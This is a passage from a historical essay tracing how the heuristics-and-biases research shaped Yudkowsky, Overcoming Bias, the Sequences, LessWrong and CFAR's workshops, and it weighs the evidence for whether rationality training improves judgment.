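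The mailing lists provide a partial check on Yudkowsky's recollections. In February 2001, somebody forwarded an article describing behavioural economics as a heresy. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that Kahneman and Tversky were "complete orthodoxy to me" and that he had never learned it any other way. So he knew their names, and something about framing effects and loss aversion, at least a year before Gilliam gave him the book. Perhaps he had already seen the web page, although "never learned it any other way" fits poorly with his later memory of being startled. He wrote the post six and a half months after the Institute's founding and more than four years after his letter about enhancing intelligence.

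This is strong evidence that psychology did not lead him to AI. It is weaker evidence about what made him afraid of AI, because Gilliam may have given him the book only months before or after he changed his mind in late 2002. The book could have made him more willing to doubt his own arguments. The case against giving it a larger role rests on his own explanation, written six years later, in which he credits optimisation and Jaynes. Hanson, by contrast, was citing the psychologists by 1990, and the surviving posts show him debating superintelligence only from 1996.

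According to the essay, Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, a 1988 book about using probability in AI, also convinced Yudkowsky that precision saves time, because he could see how many years he might have wasted on improvised systems without the book. (Hanson had cited it in 1990.) The essay's maxim that one should do only what one must do, and cannot do in any other way, comes from Ursula Le Guin's fantasy novel *The Farthest Shore*.

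Commentators have suggested influences on Yudkowsky that the essay does not mention. One is Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer of the 1930s whose phrase "the map is not the territory" became popular on LessWrong. Yudkowsky could have picked up the phrase indirectly, since A. E. van Vogt built science fiction novels around Korzybski's ideas. Hanson is a more plausible candidate, because he had spent years working on bias, betting and disagreement and had been arguing with Yudkowsky since at least 1998, but the essay does not credit him either.

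Yudkowsky came to treat the 1982 volume *Judgment Under Uncertainty* as required reading. When a critic on SL4 disputed the conjunction fallacy in August 2006, Yudkowsky told him to go and read the manual, naming that book.

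## The Future of Humanity Institute, Overcoming Bias and the Sequences, 2005 to 2009

In 2005 Bostrom, who had argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligence on the extropians' list, founded an institute of his own at Oxford. The money came from James Martin, a writer on computing who thought that humanity faced a "make or break century" and who was paying for a whole school of interdisciplinary research at the university. He funded the Future of Humanity Institute for three years to begin with. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, found it surprising that FHI ever started, because funders like research with a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline, and FHI had none of these. (Sandberg worked there for many years, and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.)

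In its first few years, FHI could pay only three researchers besides Bostrom. They shared offices with Oxford's centre for practical ethics and spent much of their time on a European Union project about the ethics of improving human abilities. They had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant work to bring in money. Still, the institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

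Three interests gradually emerged: technologies that could change the human condition, risks to humanity's future, and how to think well about such uncertain things. Sandberg doesn't say exactly why the third joined the list, but the institute's situation suggests that its researchers had good reason to study how judgment goes wrong, because they depended heavily on their own. Experiments can settle few questions about the distant future, and a researcher who is wrong about human extinction may never find out. FHI also had far more questions than people, so it had to choose among them. In its first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the staff would concentrate on questions "amenable to analysis" where new insights would most help humanity, and they argued regularly about how to set priorities.

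### Overcoming Bias

On 20 November 2006 Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, opened a group blog called Overcoming Bias. According to its *About* page, the blog was about how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence, wishful thinking and the belief that one has already corrected for one's other biases. A notice posted three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described the blog as part of FHI. The bloggers said only that several organisations supported them and that none had paid them.

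LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists who wrote 48 posts from the blog's first 25 days. Hanson wrote 24 of them, Finney nine, Yudkowsky five and Bostrom two. These four, who together wrote five-sixths of these posts, had all been on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. None of them was a psychologist. This suggests that the blog's personal ties were to the transhumanists rather than to Kahneman and Tversky, although it took its subject from the psychologists.

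The early posts cover much besides psychology. Hanson wrote about a company that ran a prediction market in 1990 and about why academics lean left. Finney discussed Tetlock's finding that flexible, tentative thinkers forecast better than people with one big idea.

The bloggers also disagreed from the start about what a bias is. On 25 November, Bostrom defined it as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs in one direction. On 26 November, Hanson suggested thinking of it as "cheaply avoidable error". Yudkowsky, writing the same day, called it an obstacle to knowing the truth, and thought it better to point to observed patterns of error than to rely on a definition.

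Hanson's version is the furthest from the psychologists' idea. He was interested in errors that readers could fix, whereas for Tversky and Kahneman a bias was a systematic departure from a standard, whether or not anybody could do something about it. The wheel of fortune still influenced people's estimates when the experimenters paid for accuracy, so on Hanson's definition it might not have produced a bias. In December he pointed out that two biases may cancel out, so somebody who corrects only the visible one can end up less accurate. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. In his first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", he proposed that people could train their minds as they train their muscles.

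### From laboratory results to human extinction

Three months before the blog opened, Yudkowsky had drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In June 2006 he was already discussing drafts of this chapter and another on AI in a thread sent to four mailing lists, including SL4 and the extropians' later chat list.

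The chapter opens with an invented explosive, Substance P, which could destroy the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The world's leading expert guesses that the signal would have to be about 4,000 terawatts. When pressed for limits, he is 99% sure the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure it is below 80,000. He says ten terawatts is impossible. A well-known 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety had questioned experts in the same way, and Yudkowsky saw two problems with the method. Asking for a best guess first gives the expert an anchor, and he will probably not move far enough from it. People also generally make such ranges much too narrow.

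Yudkowsky then went through ten subjects, most of them standard biases, and discussed how each might distort judgments about global catastrophes. He relied on other people's experiments and noted that nobody had yet tested how people think about existential risks in particular. His conclusions therefore depended on extrapolating from laboratory tasks to judgments about human extinction. The extrapolations from availability, the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence vary considerably in quality.

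Yudkowsky began his discussion of availability with a study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how often various things cause death. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents kill as many people as disease, which actually kills about 16 times as many. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that the public's errors correlated closely with the newspapers' selective reporting, at 0.85 and 0.89. Yudkowsky combined this with research showing that people on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible, and that many refuse to buy insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. He suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

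The research on floods supports this suggestion, but the research on causes of death does not. People in that research overestimated rare and dramatic ways to die, and extinction would be one. Films also supply plenty of vivid examples. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky complained that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries. Availability could therefore make people's estimates too low or too high, and nobody can tell which without measuring, so the evidence allowed Yudkowsky to say little more than "may".

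The conjunction fallacy gave him a firmer start, because part of the argument is mathematics. An extra detail cannot make a forecast more probable. Yudkowsky applied this to reassuring forecasts as well as to frightening ones. Suppose somebody says that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one of them could kill everybody. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

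$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The safeguards leave a 41% chance of disaster, although the list sounds comforting. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. Yudkowsky applied the second finding to extinction, which could come from an asteroid, a virus, AI or something nobody has thought of, and concluded that people will tend to underestimate its total probability.

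This is sound but incomplete, because the same arithmetic also makes detailed stories of doom less likely. For a typical story about AI to come true, somebody has to build a very capable machine, the machine has to have harmful goals, and people have to fail to stop it, among other conditions. Many small risks can also add up to a small total. Seven independent risks of 1 in 1,000, for example, give only about a 0.7% chance that at least one occurs. Costello and Watts (2017) also pointed out in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that 80% or more of people commit the conjunction fallacy about some events and very few commit it about others, so the author of a detailed forecast may not have committed it.

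The step from overconfidence holds up best. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa collected 1,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, each a range that the person was 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a 50% confidence range for how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and none of the ranges contained the answer. In another study, physicians were on average 88% sure that certain patients had pneumonia, but fewer than 20% did. When people put their odds of being right at a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time.

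Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance, without actuarial data or a precise and well-tested model, the right figure is probably "more like twenty to one", though he added that this was not an exact conversion. The inference is a good one because the expert, much like the people in the experiments, is stating an extreme probability from their own judgment. Even physicists' calculations can omit something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had not considered a reaction in lithium-7.

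But the figure of twenty to one is easy to misread. It describes how often such experts turn out to be wrong, which is different from how likely the disaster is. Let $S$ mean that the expert's argument is sound and $D$ that the disaster happens. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid S)\,P(S) + P(D \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S).$$

Suppose that the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the chance of disaster in that case, $P(D \mid \text{not } S)$, is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of disaster is then $10^{-6} \times 0.95 + 10^{-3} \times 0.05$, or about 1 in 20,000. That is about 50 times the expert's estimate of 1 in a million, but only about a thousandth of the 5% chance that the argument is unsound. The psychology gives us a reason to distrust the expert's number, but somebody still has to estimate $P(D \mid \text{not } S)$, which requires knowledge of explosives, viruses or computers.

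Some of the chapter is about how much people care rather than what they believe. In one study, people were willing to pay an average of $80 in extra tax to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky thought people respond to human deaths similarly, so that going from 10 million deaths to 100 million hardly strengthens their determination to act. But calling this an error requires assuming that ten times as many deaths are roughly ten times as bad. Most people would probably accept that on reflection, but it is an ethical premise that the experiment doesn't establish.

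Yudkowsky also applied the research to himself. He had once put a 90% chance on somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he now called "complete gibberish". He also remembered that AI had not made him anxious at first because he expected such large benefits from it. He gave this as an example of the affect heuristic, the tendency to let a general good or bad feeling about something determine both how useful and how dangerous it seems. The research gave him a way to describe this mistake, though it may not have been what led him to notice it.

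### Loosemore's objection

Yudkowsky had tried out his argument about the conjunction fallacy on SL4 in May 2006, when a member asked him about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. Yudkowsky pasted in a section of his draft and said that the book contained "far, far too many details to be true". It is more probable, for example, that somebody will create AI than that somebody will create it by reverse-engineering the human brain. He then admitted that one could say the same about a detailed physics textbook, and that he ought to show that some particular detail was wrong.

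In the same message he said that he had become aware of heuristics and biases only in 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier ideas about the future. That date can't be quite right, since he was writing about Kahneman and Tversky in 2001, but it may be when he began to read them seriously. If it were right, he would have learned about the research after he became alarmed about AI in late 2002.

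About two hours later, Richard Loosemore (2006), who had a background in cognitive science, objected to the whole approach in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued, much as Gigerenzer had, that people given the Linda problem work out what an incomplete question probably means, and so take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

Loosemore realised that this could not explain a different experiment in Yudkowsky's message. In that experiment, one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a separate group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, though neither group saw the other's question. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed that the earthquake would cause a flood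 and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake.

His last objection was that a futurist like Kurzweil may be listing several trends that could each contribute, or several partly independent arguments for the same conclusion, rather than details that must all come true together. In those cases it makes no sense to multiply the probabilities.

Yudkowsky replied that the first of these ideas was an "Old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experimenters had disproved many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore protested that he had discussed such questions with psychologists of reasoning for years. He said he had tried the die problem himself and chosen the wrong sequence, having noticed the proportions of red and green but missed that one sequence was shorter. He thought such mental shortcuts might belong to a powerful way of thinking that does not use logic, and that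 psychologists were wrong to regard them only as mistakes.

On 25 August, Yudkowsky replied that Loosemore had described the representativeness heuristic, and that researchers studied biases because they reveal such heuristics, which are often useful. He had looked up two of the people Loosemore mentioned, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed. The next day Loosemore reposted his original argument, essentially unchanged.

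Yudkowsky was right that psychologists had tested the objection about Linda, but wrong to treat the matter as closed, because Hertwig and Gigerenzer had supported it with a series of their own studies in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. Loosemore offered a plausible explanation of why people make the mistake about the flood, but it is still a mistake. A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so people who forgot about earthquakes gave too low an estimate.

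His point about futurists was the best of the three, and Yudkowsky's August message did not answer it. Suppose again that a writer gives five independent reasons, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the conclusion needs all five, it has a 59% chance of being true. If any one of them is enough, the chance that the conclusion is supported rises to

$$1 - 0.1^5 = 0.99999.$$

The same list of reasons can be very weak or very strong, and a reader has to understand the argument to know which. In the chapter, Yudkowsky avoided this problem by stipulating that the failure of any one safeguard would be fatal, but he could not make the same assumption about Kurzweil's book.

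The quarrel may have improved the chapter. The version that Yudkowsky posted in May goes straight from Linda to the professional forecasters in Istanbul. His draft of 31 August, six days after his reply to Loosemore, adds a passage on whether people misread "probable" or "bank teller". He answers with the die experiment, which he had earlier cut. He returned to the question in a September 2007 essay for Overcoming Bias, *Conjunction controversy or how they nail it down*. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes the essay's opening, in which Yudkowsky accepted that experiments "are not beyond questioning" but complained that people who dislike a result usually say that the participants misunderstood.

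### The warning about sophisticated arguers

Yudkowsky warned in the chapter that teaching people about biases could be dangerous. He based this warning on a study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong views rated arguments for their own side more highly and put more effort into attacking opposing ones. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held more extreme views than before. These effects were stronger among students who knew more about politics, apparently because they had more knowledge to use against opposing arguments.

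All six of the researchers' predictions came true. Yudkowsky imagined a reader dismissing the study for that reason, as an example of confirmation bias. In that case, he wrote, "I have actually harmed you", because he had taught the reader another bias to accuse people of, and so another way to refuse to change their mind. For the same reason, he avoided telling people about overconfidence before he had told them about confirmation bias. At the end of the chapter he advised readers to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before discussing the opponent's psychology, which hardly matters if the facts are right.

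The advice is good, but the evidence for the danger is indirect. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, and nobody in their experiments learned about biases. In *Biases*, his introduction to the 2015 edition of Yudkowsky's essays, Bensinger repeated the warning and cited some later research. In one study, people predicted that knowing a painting was by a famous artist would affect their opinion of it. It did, yet afterwards they claimed to have been objective. In another, 76 people waiting in airports rated themselves much less biased, on average, than the typical person there. These studies make it likely that people who learn about biases will mostly notice them in others. They don't show whether such people end up reasoning worse than if they had learned nothing.

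In the same chapter, Yudkowsky said that people sometimes asked him why, if a certain existential risk was real, more people weren't doing something about it. He answered with a long list of psychological explanations. People may be overconfident, misled by films, able to get moral satisfaction more easily from other charities, or waiting for somebody else to react first. He didn't include the possibility that some people had studied the arguments and found them weak. A reader who already worried about AI could use this list to dismiss people who disagreed, which is the kind of misuse he had warned against.

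### What the Sequences contain

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays for Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong. Readers call them the Sequences, because he arranged many of them in series that build on one another. MIRI published them in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a book of 26 sequences in six parts:

| Part | Sequences | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Map and Territory | 4 | Bias, belief, evidence and Bayesian reasoning |
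| How to Actually Change Your Mind | 7 | Confirmation bias, self-deception, arguing for a side |
| The Machine in the Ghost | 3 | Evolution, minds as goal-directed systems, the use of words |
| Mere Reality | 6 | Physics, consciousness, the limits of science |
| Mere Goodness | 3 | Ethics and human values |
| Becoming Stronger | 3 | Yudkowsky's own mistakes, hard problems, rationalist groups |

The psychology of judgment is most prominent at the beginning of the book. The first sequence, *Predictably Wrong*, has ten essays, including ones on availability, the planning fallacy and the conjunction fallacy ("Burdensome Details"). Essays elsewhere deal with hindsight, anchoring and Peter Wason's experiment on testing hypotheses. Yudkowsky had already described most of this research in his 2006 chapter.

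The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting a project to go as smoothly as one hopes. Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked psychology students for a realistic estimate of when they would hand in their theses, and for another that assumed everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, which was 22 days longer than their realistic estimate and 7 days longer than their worst-case estimate.

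Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem to have been predictable. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely they would have thought each of four outcomes. For each outcome, students who had been told it was the real one rated it as substantially more likely than the other students did. Yudkowsky also cited an anchoring experiment about the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States. A first question that mentioned the absurd year 1215 or 1992 influenced people's answers as strongly as one that mentioned 1905 or 1939.

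In Wason's experiment, participants try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The experimenter tells them that 2-4-6 fits the rule, and they can propose other sets and ask whether those fit too. Somebody who suspects that the numbers go up by two will try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fit, and confidently announce that as the rule. But the actual rule is only that the numbers must ascend. 21% of Wason's participants found it, because most of them proposed only sets that fitted their own theory. To discover the mistake, they needed to try a set that the theory ruled out, such as 1-2-3.

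Yudkowsky then turned to subjects far from Kahneman and Tversky's work. Following Jaynes, he presented Bayes' theorem as a law that any good reasoner must obey, and used it to explain what evidence is and why a theory that can explain everything is worthless. He used evolution to explain why people have the minds they do, and wrote about misleading definitions, quantum mechanics, consciousness, ethics and the goals an artificial mind might have.

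Yudkowsky's essays on evolution in the Sequences put him on both sides of an academic dispute, though he showed little sign of finding the two views hard to reconcile. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists believed that people reason well about probability when they get information in a natural form, such as counts. *Ending the Rationality Wars* describes the apparent conflict between this view and the heuristics-and-biases tradition as one between "two sharply divergent assessments" of human reasoning. Drawing on both is defensible, since evolution can explain why a shortcut usually works and experiments can show where it fails. Bensinger also accepted one of Gigerenzer's main results in his introduction, telling readers that they can reduce base-rate neglect by thinking in frequencies.

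About 40 of the first 157 entries in the book's *Bibliography* (Albert to Moore) are works on judgment, choice or the perception of risk. Nearly 30 more are from social psychology, including several on how good looks affect jurors, voters and employers. The remaining entries, more than half, include works by Darwin, physics textbooks, papers on AI, philosophy of mind and at least eight fantasy or science fiction novels. Jaynes has three entries and Gigerenzer has one, a paper on presenting problems as frequencies.

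This quarter is probably an overestimate of the psychologists' share of the text. Bensinger added some of the studies in 2015, and essays about experiments need more references than essays about ethics or the author's childhood. By subject, only the opening sequence is mainly about cognitive bias in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. Including the seven sequences on changing one's mind, which use a good deal of social psychology, brings the total to eight of 26. The 2006 chapter was quite different. All four books that Yudkowsky recommended at the end of it are introductions to judgment research or collections of it. About 18 of the 40 works on judgment in the bibliography were already in the chapter's references, so much of the psychology in the Sequences is what he had collected for Bostrom and Ćirković.

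### From describing errors to prescribing a discipline

Kahneman and Tversky studied errors mainly to find out how people think. Yudkowsky understood this, and had explained it to Loosemore, but he wanted something else from their work. In one of his first Overcoming Bias posts, which Alignment Forum's *Heuristics & Biases* page still draws on, he wrote that "we are here to pursue the great human quest for truth", and that people should therefore try to overcome any obstacles, "whether we call them 'biases' or not". Psychologists need to separate biases from ignorance, dishonesty and bad philosophy because these have different causes, but the distinction matters less to someone who only wants to remove obstacles. This helps to explain how a series that began with biases could go on to cover quantum mechanics and ethics.

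It also explains why he wanted training. In the 2006 chapter he complained that nobody had told him to study biases when he started to work on AI, and called for a curriculum for people who think about existential risks. Bensinger later described the aim of the collected essays as laying the groundwork for "rationality 'expertise'". He thought readers had to understand why good reasoning works, and not just learn lists of biases. In support, he quoted research by Sebastian Serfas, which found that courses in accounting protected people from the sunk-cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon something after spending money on it, but years of experience in finance did not.

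That is encouraging, but accounting students learn about sunk costs directly, and it doesn't follow that a general education in rationality would protect people from many different errors. The studies in Yudkowsky's own chapter gave mixed results. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Only 24% of those who knew no more than the city had known at the time thought precautions were necessary, but 57% of those who knew the flood had happened called the city negligent. Explicitly telling people to avoid hindsight bias lowered this only to 56%. Alpert and Raiffa had more success with overconfidence. After they gave people their scores, explained calibration at length and tested them again, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still well above the 2% expected with good calibration.

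Yudkowsky did not measure whether his essays made readers' judgments more accurate. In the last sequence, he discussed how groups might teach rationality and test whether the teaching worked. Early in 2009 he moved from Overcoming Bias to a new site, LessWrong, which he intended for a community that would practise rationality together.

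## LessWrong, CFAR and the attempt to train better judgment, 2009 to 2026

LessWrong at first ran on a modified version of Reddit's software, which let members write posts and vote other people's up or down. Yudkowsky brought his essays over from Overcoming Bias to give members something to start from. The EA Forum, a similar site for effective altruists, quotes LessWrong's description of itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Within weeks of the launch, members were arguing about whether this art helped anyone.

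### Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander, then a medical student and later one of the movement's most widely read writers, raised the question in April. *Extreme Rationality* (Alexander, 2009) asked only what the two blogs could add to the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. Another member had recently invited readers to list the benefits they had noticed. Only a handful answered, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Alexander himself had gained a lot of mental clarity, but almost nothing in money, status or discoveries.

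He guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success in life was about 0.1. If so, training would account for only about 1% of the variation in success, since $0.1^2 = 0.01$. His main explanation was that people often lack the willpower to do what they know they should, so better decisions won't help them much. He also thought people already reason fairly well about business and other matters where mistakes hurt them, and save their wilder ideas for politics and religion.

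Alexander proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or a month. For each one, they would note whether they had reasoned about it, whether there was at least a 33% chance that a technique from the blogs had changed the result, and whether they then did what they had decided. After trying this for a few days, he found that he hardly ever used the techniques. He admitted that the experiment was badly controlled, though it did record behaviour.

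One reader replied that people make many predictable mistakes, such as spending years training for a well-paid job without looking up the pay or the chances of getting it. Such mistakes are a good reason to want better habits, but they don't show that reading LessWrong produces better habits.

Other members went back to the academic research. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's director that year, summarised it for the site in *The Cognitive Science of Rationality*. He wrote that intelligence does not protect against some errors, and distinguished epistemic rationality, forming true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, making decisions that get you what you want. In another post, *Is Rationality Teachable?*, he reviewed attempts to reduce bias, known as debiasing. Teaching people to translate probabilities into frequencies helped with base rates, as Gigerenzer would have expected.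 Warnings had reduced hindsight bias and framing effects in some studies, but had done little about anchoring. Muehlhauser was hopeful, perhaps a little too hopeful about hindsight bias, since a warning had barely changed people's judgments in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment.

### Decline and relaunch

LessWrong lost its main authors around 2013. Yudkowsky put most of his effort into fiction, including a long Harry Potter novel he had been publishing in instalments since 2010, and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Many readers followed Alexander, and others moved their conversations to Facebook and Tumblr. The site stayed online but was much less active.

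In November 2016 Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, argued in a post on the old site that the community needed a single place for discussion. She thought that people writing on scattered blogs couldn't rely on others having read an earlier argument, so they repeated it instead of building on it. Oliver Habryka and a small team rebuilt the site, opened the new version for public testing in September 2017, and replaced the old one in March 2018. Their organisation, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, still runs the site.

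The new team introduced an annual review in which members criticise posts from an earlier year and vote on which have held up. This gives readers a chance to notice that a popular idea was wrong, but a post can do well in the vote without anybody having tested its claims.

### What CFAR taught

Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR to teach in person what the site had taught in writing. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch describes the workshops as informed by research in the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky and by data from earlier workshops. CFAR held about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020, most lasting four days or a little more. The first ones worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, participants included a police officer and a Spanish teacher who had never come across these ideas.

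In a fundraising appeal that December, CFAR said it wanted to create people who could solve important problems, whatever those turned out to be. It hoped to make them more competent, more eager to do good, and more accurate in their beliefs. Kahneman and Tversky had studied accuracy but said little about following through on plans or overcoming fear, which took up much of the workshops.

Some of CFAR's techniques came directly from published research. A LessWrong discussion, *Is it correct to compare CFAR with religions and mumbo jumbo?*, quotes the examples CFAR listed on its website. "Consider the opposite" means asking whether there is any reason your first view might be wrong, and experimenters had found that it reduces overconfidence, hindsight bias and anchoring. Reference class forecasting, a remedy for the planning fallacy, means predicting how long a project will take from how long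 similar ones took. CFAR also pointed to cognitive therapy, in which depressed or anxious people learn to ask what evidence they have for an assumption.

The staff adapted or invented other techniques. "Murphyjitsu", for example, is a mixture of the two. Suppose you plan to go running three times a week.

1. Imagine that three months have passed and you have given up. Notice how surprised you are.
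2. If you aren't very surprised, ask what probably went wrong. Perhaps you kept getting home late and tired.
3. Change the plan to deal with that. You could run before work instead, and decide that when the alarm rings at seven you will put on your running shoes.
4. Imagine failure again, and go on repairing the plan until you would be shocked to hear that it had failed.

The first two steps come from the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for teams about to commit to a project. The rule about the alarm is an implementation intention, a plan to do a particular thing in a particular situation. Peter Gollwitzer and others had tested such plans in many experiments. CFAR's staff contributed the name, the repetition of the exercise, and the use of surprise to decide when to stop.

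Surprise is a doubtful guide to whether a plan will work. Kahneman and Klein agreed in a 2009 paper that intuition is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Your sense of whether you will keep up a habit may meet that standard, since you have seen yourself quit before, but your sense of whether a new company will succeed probably doesn't. Imagining trouble isn't enough either, because the students Buehler studied overran even their worst-case estimates. Reference class forecasting avoids this problem by using counts of past cases instead of imagination.

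| Technique | What a participant does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the opposite | Looks for reasons the first answer could be wrong | Debiasing experiments |
| Reference class forecasting | Predicts from how similar projects went | Research on the planning fallacy |
| Trigger-action plans | Ties an action to a definite cue | Gollwitzer's implementation intentions |
| Murphyjitsu | Imagines failure and repairs the plan | Klein's premortem, adapted by staff |
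| Propagating urges | Uses vivid images to make a dull task feel as attractive as its goal | CFAR staff |
| Double crux | Looks, with an opponent, for a belief that would change both their minds | CFAR staff |

In *The Center for Applied Rationality*, a short article for a philosophy newsletter, Schubert (2014) used propagating urges as an example of CFAR's approach. Many psychologists thought intuitive errors were almost impossible to train away, but CFAR hoped to train the intuitions themselves. Participants rated the workshops 9.3 out of 10 on average. The rating shows that they enjoyed the workshops, which matters to an organisation funded partly by fees, but it doesn't show that they learned anything.

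Not everyone liked the emphasis on personal effectiveness. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a participant, wrote in *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg* that the classes were much better honed than in 2011, but that CFAR seemed to have neglected or abandoned much of the material on forming accurate beliefs. *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)* records a session that Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, taught for effective altruists. Its central question was "Do you know what you're doing, and why you're doing it?", and its subjects included how to manage one's habits and copy other people's useful skills. Leah Libresco, an instructor for a year, used to describe her job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain".

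### Slovic, Stanovich and the staff

Two well-known psychologists advised CFAR. Paul Slovic co-edited *Judgment under Uncertainty* with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the founders of the field. Keith Stanovich, at the University of Toronto, studies why intelligent people make irrational decisions.

It is hard to find anything that either of them did for CFAR. Slovic's CV (2025) lists dozens of advisory posts over fifty years, including work for Genocide Watch, the Food and Drug Administration and the Secret Service, but not CFAR. He may have left out a small commitment, but CFAR can't have been a large part of his working life. CFAR's staff page no longer lists any advisers.

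Stanovich's interests were closer to CFAR's. He believes people can learn to reason better, and his *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018) suggested that growing rationality may have helped to relieve some social problems. The Templeton Foundation gave him $999,376 to develop a test of rationality comparable to an IQ test. In the LessWrong discussion about mumbo jumbo, one member pointed out that CFAR could use the test to see whether its workshops made people more rational, but didn't know whether Stanovich had done more for CFAR than lend it his name. Another replied that the test did not exist yet. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published it in 2016, too late for CFAR's main study of its participants, which used one question from Stanovich and Toplak's earlier work.

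The stronger tie was through Dan Keys, who ran CFAR's research. He had a master's degree in social psychology from Cornell and had published on judgment and decision making. Because of him, CFAR tried to measure its results with methods that psychologists would recognise.

### Bias questions on the LessWrong survey

In the question borrowed from Stanovich and Toplak, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

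In Toplak and Stanovich's 2002 study, 14% of participants got this right, compared with 46% on LessWrong's 2012 survey. The question was one of five that Keys had adapted from the research on biases. He reported in a post that year, *Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias*, that members did better than the people in published studies on all four questions where he could compare them, though they still showed clear bias on two or three. Members who had read more of the Sequences tended to do better, even when he accounted for measures of intelligence.

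This is the most favourable evidence that reading LessWrong improves judgment, but it could also be explained by who reads the site, since people who like probability puzzles are likely to read more of the Sequences and stay longer. Some had probably seen these particular puzzles before, because the site was full of them. Testing the same people before and after they read the Sequences would have been necessary to separate the effect of reading from the kind of person who reads.

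### CFAR's follow-up study

CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Keys, surveyed people about a week before they attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was 27. Keys expressed each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

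| Measure | *d* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| The question about Anne | 0.19 | No |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
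| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations, including about one's own biases | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one, so the participants' lives, or how they described them, had probably changed. But the five largest improvements were all on questions that CFAR had supplied. On the established psychological scales, no improvement was larger than 0.24.

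One of CFAR's own questions asked whether people plan for obstacles in advance, which is what Murphyjitsu teaches. Keys recognised that someone who has spent four days hearing that this is good to do may rate themselves higher on it without planning any more than before. He therefore thought readers should give less weight to that result and to the one about emotions.

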